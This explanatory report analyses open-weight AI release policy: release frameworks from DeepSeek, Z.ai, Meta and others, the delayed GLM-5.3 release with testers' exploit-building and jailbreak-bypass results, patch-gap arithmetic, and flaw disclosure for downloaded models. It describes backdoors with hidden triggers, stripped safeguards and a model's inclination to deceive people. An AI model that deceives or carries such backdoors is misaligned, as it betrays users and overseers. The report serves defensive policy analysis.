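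### Whether the framework could bind a developer

An outsider could check some of these requirements, because a developer has either met them or not. One is worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues call a necessary step for open-weight release. Another is the rule about retesting.

The zones are much less precise, and a developer could claim to have followed the framework whether it published or withheld the same model. For example, a developer whose stripped model is slightly better than any open-weight model at finding software flaws could argue for green because large companies now patch quickly, or for yellow because hospitals don't. The framework gives no units for the four dimensions and no rule for weighing them against each other, and it recommends a "holistic judgment" of all four. It also calls for a lower capability threshold for open weights but doesn't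 specify how much lower.

Resilience is probably the easiest dimension to overstate. A developer that wants to publish a model can claim that society is ready for it and that the release will make society more resilient. Both claims may be true, but neither is easy to check before the release.

The red lines may be firmer. Tse and colleagues take them from a companion document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which specifies them separately for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. But even when a line is clear, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed it, and that will usually be the developer.

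There is a reasonable case for leaving out numerical limits, because models improve quickly enough to make a limit on a particular test obsolete within months, and a developer can train towards a known limit. Tse and colleagues describe their work as a foundation to build on and say it "does not offer definitive answers". At present, the work is more useful as a list of what a developer should consider than as a promise that others could enforce.

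### DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026

DeepSeek turned some of these ideas into company rules. On December 3, 2026, it posted a 12-page summary of a risk management policy on its website, about a week after Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights but separated the decision to offer a model as a service from the decision to publish its weights. According to ChinaTechNews, approval for one does not carry over to the other.

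DeepSeek would test every candidate for open release, without service-level filters, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, it would compare the candidate with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and use the comparison to place the candidate in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
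|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the model against red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased rollout and get committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, document it internally and get committee approval |

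TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek assigns tiers by risk area rather than overall ranking. This is sensible because a model with a mediocre average score could still lead in biology.

The approving body is DeepSeek's ethics committee, which has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that members come from teams including management, security, legal, product and operations, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires safety evaluators to be organisationally independent of release managers. However, the committee's permanent members work for the company that wants to release the model.

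If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (凤凰网, 2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng. The company evaluates what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article by the business reporter Liu Xiaojie, gives the example that DeepSeek distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its inclination to do so. A lack of inclination is less reassuring when the weights are published, since fine-tuning can change a model's inclinations.

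The policy is more definite than the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework in one respect, because outsiders who have the weights can test whether a model is "stronger than the best open-weight model in this area". The safety margin for L3 is harder to test. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis. Future model cards would state which risks the company evaluated and why it released the model, but this may not be enough for outsiders to check its conclusion and reasons.

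Like the invented series above, the tiers have a moving baseline. Once DeepSeek or anyone else publishes an L2 model, that model becomes the new open-weight reference, and every model below it is L1. L1 models go through standard procedures and skip the extra red-line analysis. The L3 boundary moves too, so a model that matches the best closed models in January could drop to L2 by May if those models improve, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. The red lines are the policy's only absolute limit, and they apply in full only to models that are ahead of the open-weight field.

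Concordia AI, for example, found the August version of V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so the model would presumably be in tier L1. Its weak resistance to jailbreaks would not move it to a higher tier, because the tiers measure capability. Leaving out jailbreak resistance is defensible for open-weight models, since an attacker can remove the refusals anyway.

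DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Framework 2.0* and defines them by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). These criteria omit societal resilience, which makes the rule harder to interpret loosely but also gives DeepSeek less scope to relax a decision when defences improve.

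It is unclear whether DeepSeek's policy still stands. Guancha noticed on December 4 that the document had disappeared from the company's website, and described its contents from copies that other people had saved. Its article gives no reason for the removal. On December 5, ChinaTechNews described the policy as current and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may only be revising it. The document is still good evidence of what DeepSeek considered, but until the company explains the removal, it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek will do.

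### Three other approaches

Thinking Machines Lab organises its release decision around two questions: whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it. The first question covers which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The second covers defences such as early patching, catching attacks in progress, and research that uses AI models to strengthen security.

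The company admits that the two are in tension, because defenders prepare by working with capable models, but every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Its answer is to widen access in steps, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each one and moving quickly enough that what defenders learn remains relevant. The company gives no measure of readiness, so its second question has much the same weakness as societal resilience in the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework.

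Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) started from catastrophic scenarios in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. It would not release a model that gave significant help towards one, but would release models that did not. The word "uniquely" limits the most serious category to marginal risk, because a model cannot uniquely enable an attack that another available tool also enables. Meta has since published an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Tse and colleagues cite as a developer's acknowledgement that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped.

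The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. CFG also wants governments and the public to build their capacity to deal with open models.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, as it often is. Under a marginal-risk standard, a developer that finds no sign of added danger can publish. Under CFG's standard, the developer must show that the danger is manageable, and a test that finds no dangerous capability may not be enough. This could be very hard to show for a model near the frontier whose safeguards outsiders can remove. CFG's standard would therefore prevent more releases than a marginal-risk standard, including both harmful and harmless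 ones.

### Options between a service and a download

All of these approaches assume that a developer has choices other than keeping a model closed or publishing it.

| Option | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | Developer | Filter, log, ban and patch | Users depend on the developer's permission |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Developer | Also screen training examples and delete derivatives | Customers may train away safeguards |
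| Gated download | Approved users | Reject applicants and enforce a contract | One leak amounts to open release |
| Delayed weights | Developer, then everyone | Repair the model and warn defenders before the date | The delay may end before defenders are ready |
| Encrypted weights | Users, in locked form | Withhold the key | Nobody has demonstrated it at frontier scale |

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt the model to their own work, but doesn't give them the privacy or continuity of a downloaded copy. Thinking Machines Lab lists it as one possible stage of release and sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker.

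With a gated download, the developer checks who someone is before giving them a copy of the model. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly online. Gating can still delay misuse and deter casual abusers, but a developer should probably not rely on it for a model it would be unwilling to see published.

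Staged release can also mean publishing a family of models in order of size, smallest first. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing a small version in February and the full 1.5-billion-weight model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This works only if misuse of the small model would reveal something about the large one. If only the large model can hack, for example, releasing the small one first gives no warning of that risk.

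A developer can instead offer the finished model as a service and publish the weights later, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. If they fix 5% of the remaining flaws each week (an invented rate), about 90% will be left after two weeks and about half after three months. A fixed release date is easy to announce and plan around, but a condition, such as waiting until the main software vendors have issued patches, is more closely tied to the danger. However, the condition may never be met, and the developer can then keep the model closed indefinitely while calling it open.

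### Whether gates favour incumbents

Under a stricter threshold for published weights, a closed company may be able to sell its model while an open company with an equally capable one has to hold its weights back. Testing adds to the imbalance because large companies can pay for it more easily. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek's tiers might also restrict users outside China, who could get the most capable models only through a hosted service and would have to run older or less risky ones locally.

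Most open-weight models are far below these limits, and Tse and colleagues would ask little of developers well below the frontier. A developer that withholds its weights can also still compete by selling a service, as DeepSeek does. These replies work for small developers but less well for a new company whose open model has caught up with the leaders. The gate would be strictest just when that company would put the most competitive pressure on them. This effect on competition may be justified if the danger is real, but it is also a reason for someone other than the leading companies to judge how dangerous a model is. Voluntary gates still leave more room for competition than the government bans some people have proposed.

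### Whether a rival will release anyway

Withholding a model may achieve little if somebody else publishes an equally capable one soon after. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* describes how, within weeks of one release that relied on a company's internal framework, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

The objection follows from the definition of marginal risk. If a release would add harm M₀ when nobody else publishes, and a rival has probability q of publishing an equivalent model at the same time regardless, the expected marginal harm is about (1 − q) × M₀. At q = 0.8, four-fifths of the expected harm would happen anyway.

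However, the public benefits shrink by the same factor, because a rival's model that gave attackers the same help would also give it to defenders and researchers. The company's own gains in customers and reputation don't shrink in the same way, and may even depend on publishing first. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious when a developer relies on this argument.

The estimate of q can also be circular. Two developers may each expect the other to publish and treat this as permission, although neither would have published if they had trusted each other to hold back. Timing also matters, because publishing four months ahead of a rival gives attackers the capability four months sooner and leaves defenders four months less to prepare.

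Some evidence suggests that rivals do not always publish everything they can. Moonshot reduced the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, and 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced steps to limit their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. None of these companies gave up open weights, so their restraint is partial. It still suggests that q is lower for a model's most dangerous capabilities than for the model as a whole, and that a developer can publish most of what users want while holding back the capabilities that worry it, if the two can be separated.

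## What a delayed release gave defenders: the case of GLM-5.3

Z.ai finished GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because it considered the model too good at hacking to publish immediately. Several outside groups have since tested the model, so there is some evidence on whether the delay was long enough to help defenders.

### Z.ai's announcement and the two-week wait

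Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday, August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June. The new hacking skill therefore came mostly from further training. A well-funded group with good training methods could have tried similar training on GLM-5.2's public weights, whatever Z.ai decided about releasing GLM-5.3.

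In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at using them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build an exploit (working code that uses a flaw to attack a program), while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Defenders benefit mostly from finding flaws, while attackers need both skills, so the weaker exploit score was mildly good news for defenders.

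Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected partners and verified users could use its most sensitive cybersecurity functions, an arrangement that KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* calls "trusted access". *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three layers of protection, which are screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the last is part of the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that after publication it could not control how people changed or used the model.

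Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. On the day of the announcement, it opened a disclosure site where it credited its GLM models with finding 2,436 flaws, more than 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, in 269 software projects. Some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

The weights came out before the end of August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such capabilities three days after the announcement. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to worry, since it sells restricted access to a competing model.

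### What outside testers found

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. CAISI also uses ExploitBench, and counts how many tasks a model carries through each stage of building an exploit. In a joint test with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32% on it, ahead of GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported a much higher 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which fits CAISI's ranking, but the size of the difference means little because the testers and settings differed. According to the *GLM-5.3* model page, Z.ai ran 41 tasks and combined the stages the model reached across three revisions of each, which gives a higher score than counting any single revision.

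CAISI does not sell a model, but it is part of a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival, and in August the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. CAISI's finding is easier to trust because testers with other interests reached similar conclusions.

Anthropic's assessment followed on September 29. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic considers the two models nearly equal at this, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written summary of a news report. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

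Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted Mythos Preview to vetted defenders under Project Glasswing, so a finding that open release is dangerous supports its own policy. The comparison of safeguards also favours closed models, because Claude's include service-level filters. Fasano and colleagues do say that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. The high bypass rates matter for judging the delay because Z.ai had cited stronger safeguards as one reason for it. According to Le Fil IA, versions with the safeguards removed were circulating by the end of September.

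Two later tests had similar results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in a study by the security research firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though counting a single success is a generous standard. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

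### The patch gap

Software makers often publish a fix before users have it. Mozilla, for example, adds a fix to Firefox's public source code and ships it in a later release, which each user gets when the browser updates and restarts. The time between the fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. During the gap, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, which is still present on users' machines.

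Turning a published fix into a working exploit used to take scarce experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, then gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour, while no other Claude model in the test built more than two. The researchers tested the engine separately from the rest of the browser, so the model had fewer protections to get past than a real attacker would.

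In October, Epoch AI tried a harder version of the test with GLM-5.3, imitating an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The team targeted all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that could take a file from the computer of anyone who visited it with that version of Firefox.

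GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The $1,000 excludes most of what the team spent. Running preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment brought the total for Firefox to more than $100,000. An unsophisticated attacker would not start with such an environment, but it only has to be built once, and whoever builds it could then share or sell it.

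The six successes are also less independent than they look. In the most recent versions, every attack combined a flaw from the patch gap with a second flaw that was not yet public. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. They expect the fix to make later attacks of the same kind harder, so repeating the experiment on newer versions might succeed less often. But GLM-5.3 also found and used the second flaw, which is a more worrying skill than reading a published fix.

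Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the team also spent around $100,000 on those. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompting or a stronger open model might succeed. According to Le Fil IA's summary, Anthropic got a reliable attack on Chrome from GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of the model, for $20.40. Both results may be right, because the difficulty depends heavily on which version is attacked and what the model is given to start with. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that Chrome is harder to attack than Firefox, but little more.

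Epoch AI has no model of its own to sell, so it is the most disinterested of the three main assessors. None of the companies through which its team used GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the experiment. This complicates the case against open weights, because an attacker might have done the same through Z.ai's service without downloading the weights, at least until somebody noticed.

### How far open models trail closed ones

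Defenders gain time from the capability lag as well as from a developer's decision to delay a release. The lag is the period between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. During that period, the closed model's developer can give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the method, which is to find the closed model whose results an open-weight model matches and count the months between their release dates. AISI used two kinds of test:

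- Narrow tasks measure single skills, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. There were 70 of them, ranging from tasks for people with no security background to tasks for experts with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each.
- Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The main one has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model usually had ten runs.

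On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the main range it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

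AISI gives less weight to the longer figure because it is based on few ranges. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be somewhat shorter. The ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which probably matters more for predicting real attacks than for comparing two models. A full run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models.

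AISI warned that these figures did not predict how soon an open model would match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and the GLM-5.3 weights appeared around August 28. If the two models are nearly equal at building exploits, an open model matched that jump in a little under five months. This is only one case, and Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5, which followed Mythos Preview.

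### Which period limits defenders

| Period | Length | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's delay | About 2 weeks | Only if a developer chooses to wait |
| Capability lag for hacking | 4 to 7 months | With each advance by a closed model |
| Published fix to Firefox release | Median of 19 days in early 2026; releases are now weekly | With every fix |
| Windows update to managed computers | 7 days to reach 90%; forced restart on day 11 | With every update |
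| Fixes for business software generally | Often many weeks or months | With every fix |

Two weeks was too short for most fixes to reach users, even if someone found and repaired the flaw at once. Microsoft ships most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, which in August was the 11th, three days before Z.ai's announcement. If one of Z.ai's partners had found a Windows flaw and Microsoft had repaired it on August 14, Microsoft would normally have released the fix on September 8, more than a week after the weights became public. On Xiao and colleagues' timetable for centrally managed computers, the last forced restarts would have come on September 19. The two weeks were of some use for software that updates quickly, since Microsoft can ship a critical fix early and Firefox's weekly releases would have fitted inside the delay.

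The capability lag gives defenders time to search extensively for vulnerabilities, but so far it has not given them enough time to fix what they find. Some open-source maintainers were already struggling to keep up with Anthropic's reports in May. Adding two weeks to a five-month lag lengthens it by about a tenth, which is probably not decisive when the shortage is of people to write and check fixes.

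The patch gap differs from the other two periods because it reopens with every fix, long after the weights are public. Suppose g is the patch gap and a is the time an attacker needs to build an exploit from the published fix. Users are then open to attack for

E = max(0, g − a).

With a gap of 19 days and an expert who needs a month, E is zero because the fix arrives first. With GLM-5.3, an attacker needs two days and E is 17 days. With Mythos Preview, an attacker needs one hour and E is almost 19 days. Once attackers need only a couple of days, neither a stronger model nor a longer delay before the next model's release changes E much. Shortening the gap helps much more. With weekly browser releases and a two-day attack, E is at most five days, plus however long the user takes to restart the browser. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because a real attack also needs targets and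 a way of reaching them.

The time it takes to repair software and install the fixes therefore limits defenders more than the timing of any one release does. Early access can add to the problem, because defenders who find more flaws publish more fixes for attackers to study. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them to users faster. Xiao and colleagues would go further and rewrite important components in programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaw. Neither remedy helps much with medical devices and industrial machinery that can install updates only during rare maintenance periods. For their owners, a two-month delay is probably about as useless as a two-week one.

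### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of the results above come from tests. Evidence of real attacks with open models is much thinner.

The clearest report comes from the same week as Z.ai's announcement, when researchers at the security firm Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used what Axios calls "open-source AI agents". An agent is a model together with software that lets it act, and either part can be open-source, so the attackers may not have used an open-weight model. They cannot have used the published weights of GLM-5.3, which were not out yet. In June, two months before GLM-5.3, threat researchers told Axios for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the AI-made exploits they saw in real use were mostly not very good.

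A run of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the web programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, then became known to some people as Black October. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that researchers found the PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, which weakens the case for blaming open models. A rise in the number of flaws that defenders find also does not mean that attacks have risen.

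Events in October nevertheless led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, to reconsider. A few weeks earlier, he had written that if Claude Mythos had accidentally become open-weight in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but only as an acceleration of existing trouble. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the level people feared and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he could see little public sign of change.

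In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by this but is "nervous about it", and notes that he is not a security expert. He expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the industry has to change how it maintains software, and he now doubts that "fine" was the right word for it. He gives more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability but not collapse. He also cites Epoch AI's Firefox attack in his favour, because an exploit alone harms nobody until someone gets people to visit the malicious page.

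Lambert is right that the more dramatic warnings implied a prediction that has not come true so far. He is less convincing when he infers from GLM-5.3's release in August what would have happened if Mythos had leaked in April. By late August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months and had fixed some of the flaws that an attacker with the same ability would have looked for first. A quiet September may mean that this head start worked, in which case a leak in April would have gone worse. Two months is also a short time to see the effects, especially when misuse of private copies is so hard to detect.

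### Whether the delay was worth having

Nobody has measured what Z.ai's partners fixed during the two weeks. Z.ai published its count of 2,436 flaws on the day the delay began, so the count does not cover work done during the delay. The timetables above suggest that the direct benefit of the delay was small.

A longer delay would have helped defenders more, but only up to a point. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and Ament and colleagues thought early results showed it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If Moonshot had kept to that date, Z.ai could have delayed attackers' access by about ten more weeks at most. Those weeks would have covered two more monthly Windows updates, but they would also have kept the weights from defenders who cannot send their code to an outside service.

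The delay is easier to defend as a precedent. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying a release of weights. (Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework jointly with Z.ai, so it is not a detached observer.) Only the stated reason was new, since Moonshot had already put Kimi K3 into service some time before its weights were due. Stating a reason is useful because outsiders can then ask whether the delay served it. Anthropic's figures suggest that, for safeguards, this delay mostly did not. DeepSeek's December policy, which included phased rollouts for the most capable models, may show that the idea is spreading, though the policy's removal from the company's website makes that uncertain.

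The remaining argument is that defenders gain more from an open model than attackers do. Lambert says his own view is closer to the idea that open models "are providing balance" between the two. The flaws Z.ai found and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during a break-in at the company are real examples of defensive benefit. But Z.ai found the flaws with a model it controlled, so only the benefit to Hugging Face depended on publishing the weights.

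Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* gives the best reason to doubt that the balance favours defenders. He argues that most criminal groups are not held back by any single task, such as building exploits. A capable model on a private machine could help them with many tasks at once, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network, with no provider watching. If he is right, tests of exploit-building leave out much of what attackers gain, and faster patching counters only part of that gain.

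An article in Lawfare reaches the opposite policy conclusion to Anthropic's. It argues that keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", so governments should focus on securing government and private systems. The evidence from GLM-5.3 supports the case for securing systems better than the claim that restriction is unwinnable, since restriction gave defenders close to five months after Mythos Preview. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, which seems right for now given how little anyone knows about real attacks.

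## Reporting and fixing flaws in models already downloaded

A software maker can send users a fix, so faster patching protects them. The developer of a downloaded model can only offer a fix, so people have to report, repair and publicise its flaws differently.

### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it after they have had time to act. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) describes a process in which the people who know about a flaw repeatedly ask what they should do about it and who else needs to know, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

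In an invented case, a researcher discovers that a photo viewer runs instructions hidden in a specially made picture. She reports this privately to the viewer's maker and attaches the picture. Staff triage the report by opening the picture, confirming that the instructions run and deciding how urgent the problem is. Programmers then write and test a fix. Meanwhile, the researcher and the company observe an embargo, an agreed period in which neither publishes the details. The company gives the flaw a public identifier so that everyone uses the same name for it. On the agreed date, it publishes a description together with the fix, and users install the update, often without noticing.

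The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international effort, authorises software makers, researchers and others to issue the main identifiers for flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow each of these numbering authorities to follow its own disclosure policy.

Reporting and fixing flaws works for ordinary software because one company controls the code, the same input triggers the flaw every time, updates reach users, and users can check their version number to see whether they are affected. All four conditions may be missing for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

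### Where the same steps fail for a released model

For an open-weight model, the difficulties begin when a user tries to report a flaw. A user who notices a strange answer often cannot tell whether the fault lies with the base model's developer, someone who fine-tuned the model, the company running it or the programmers who wrote the software it runs on.

Some of these parties also have no channel for receiving reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studied 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly covered AI security in their disclosure documents. According to *Building Trust* (2024), the field has no common method for handling reports of model flaws, apart from Hugging Face's discussion pages and report button. Someone who published a derivative under a pseudonym two years ago may never respond to a report.

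Triage is harder because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a prompt gets past a model's refusals in 5% of attempts. A developer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failure (0.95²⁰) and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. With 60 tries, that chance falls to 5%. Checking a fix presents the same problem. If the prompt fails 300 times in a row, the developer can be 95% confident only that the prompt succeeds less than about 1% of the time, and the result is weak evidence about other wordings.

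A flaw in a model is harder to fix in isolation than a fault in ordinary software, which a programmer can often correct by changing a few lines. Training a model to refuse one more prompt adjusts weights that also affect its other answers, so the fix may break something else. It may also fail when the prompt is rephrased.

An embargo normally lasts until the fix is ready, but a corrected base model is only the start of the work for people with derivatives. They would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected version, and may no longer have the training examples, the budget or the interest. A maintainer could instead try to add the developer's correction to the derivative's weights:

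w(new derivative) = w(old derivative) + w(fixed base) − w(original base)

The maintainer of a fine-tuned model could merge in a correction made for the original model by adding the correction's weight changes to the fine-tuned weights, which takes very little compute. This might work if the fine-tuning and the correction both changed the weights only slightly, but the maintainer would have to test the result.

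When the developer is ready to disclose a flaw, it does not know whom to tell. A hosting platform can count downloads, but people also share copies privately, and the maker of a derivative may not name the base model. Some methods can identify undeclared derivatives, but only among models the developer can find.

### Flaws that a new file can repair

The easiest flaws to fix are those in the files and programs around the weights. Many older models come in a format based on pickle, Python's way of storing data, which can also store instructions. The computer carries out those instructions when someone loads the file, so a malicious file can steal passwords before the model produces any output. Publishing the weights in a format that cannot hold instructions, such as safetensors, fixes this. Flaws in serving software, which loads a model and passes requests to it, are ordinary software bugs,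 so the usual disclosure process suits them.

Warnings about a file tend not to reach the people who use it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged by January 2026. They found 5,040 code repositories on GitHub that between them referred to 3,757 of these models, and 1,239 applications on Hugging Face that referred to flagged models. People had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 derivatives, of which the database had flagged only 43.

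The team's main example is a small model that classifies the sentiment of a text, with more than 655,000 downloads and 24 derivatives. Only four derivatives had moved to the safer format, although converting a file is far easier than retraining a model. The original's warning did not carry over to the derivatives, and scanners had not checked most of them.

These counts measure exposure more than harm. The flagged model with the most references was one that Hugging Face uses for testing, and a mention in someone's code does not show that they loaded a dangerous file. But the team found no sign, in the recurring code patterns it examined, that programmers had verified where a model came from. Some had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

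### Flaws in what the model has learned

A refusal failure occurs when a model answers a request it should decline. Further training can make such failures rarer in the next version. Whether a refusal failure counts as a flaw depends on what the developer promised. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer can state these in a model card, a document that accompanies the model. The developer and the person reporting the problem can then use the card to argue whether it is a flaw, but a vague card leaves the developer with fewer flaws to acknowledge.

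A model may also reproduce text it memorised in training, such as someone's address. The developer can delete that text from the training data and retrain, but the old weights still contain it. The person harmed is often neither the developer nor a user, and publishing the prompt that extracts the address would harm them again.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a coding model might add a security hole to its programs only when a request mentions a certain company. Ordinary tests will probably miss this, because testers have no reason to type the trigger. Someone who modifies the model later can also insert a backdoor, as Casper and colleagues note, so a derivative may have one even if the base model does not.

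Someone who finds a security flaw normally reports it to the product's maker first. If the flaw is a backdoor, however, the maker may have planted it, and a private warning would give them time to exploit it or hide the evidence. A finder who suspects this would do better to report to an independent coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

Testing for a backdoor is fairly simple once the finder knows its trigger, but anyone who learns the trigger can also use it to attack every service running the model. If the finder keeps the trigger secret, people with derivatives of the model cannot tell whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor. The finder can still warn them to stop using the model without revealing it.

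### Which flaws get a CVE identifier

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Numbering authorities may not reject a flaw just because it concerns AI. They should also issue an identifier whether or not a fix exists, a rule that suits released models well.

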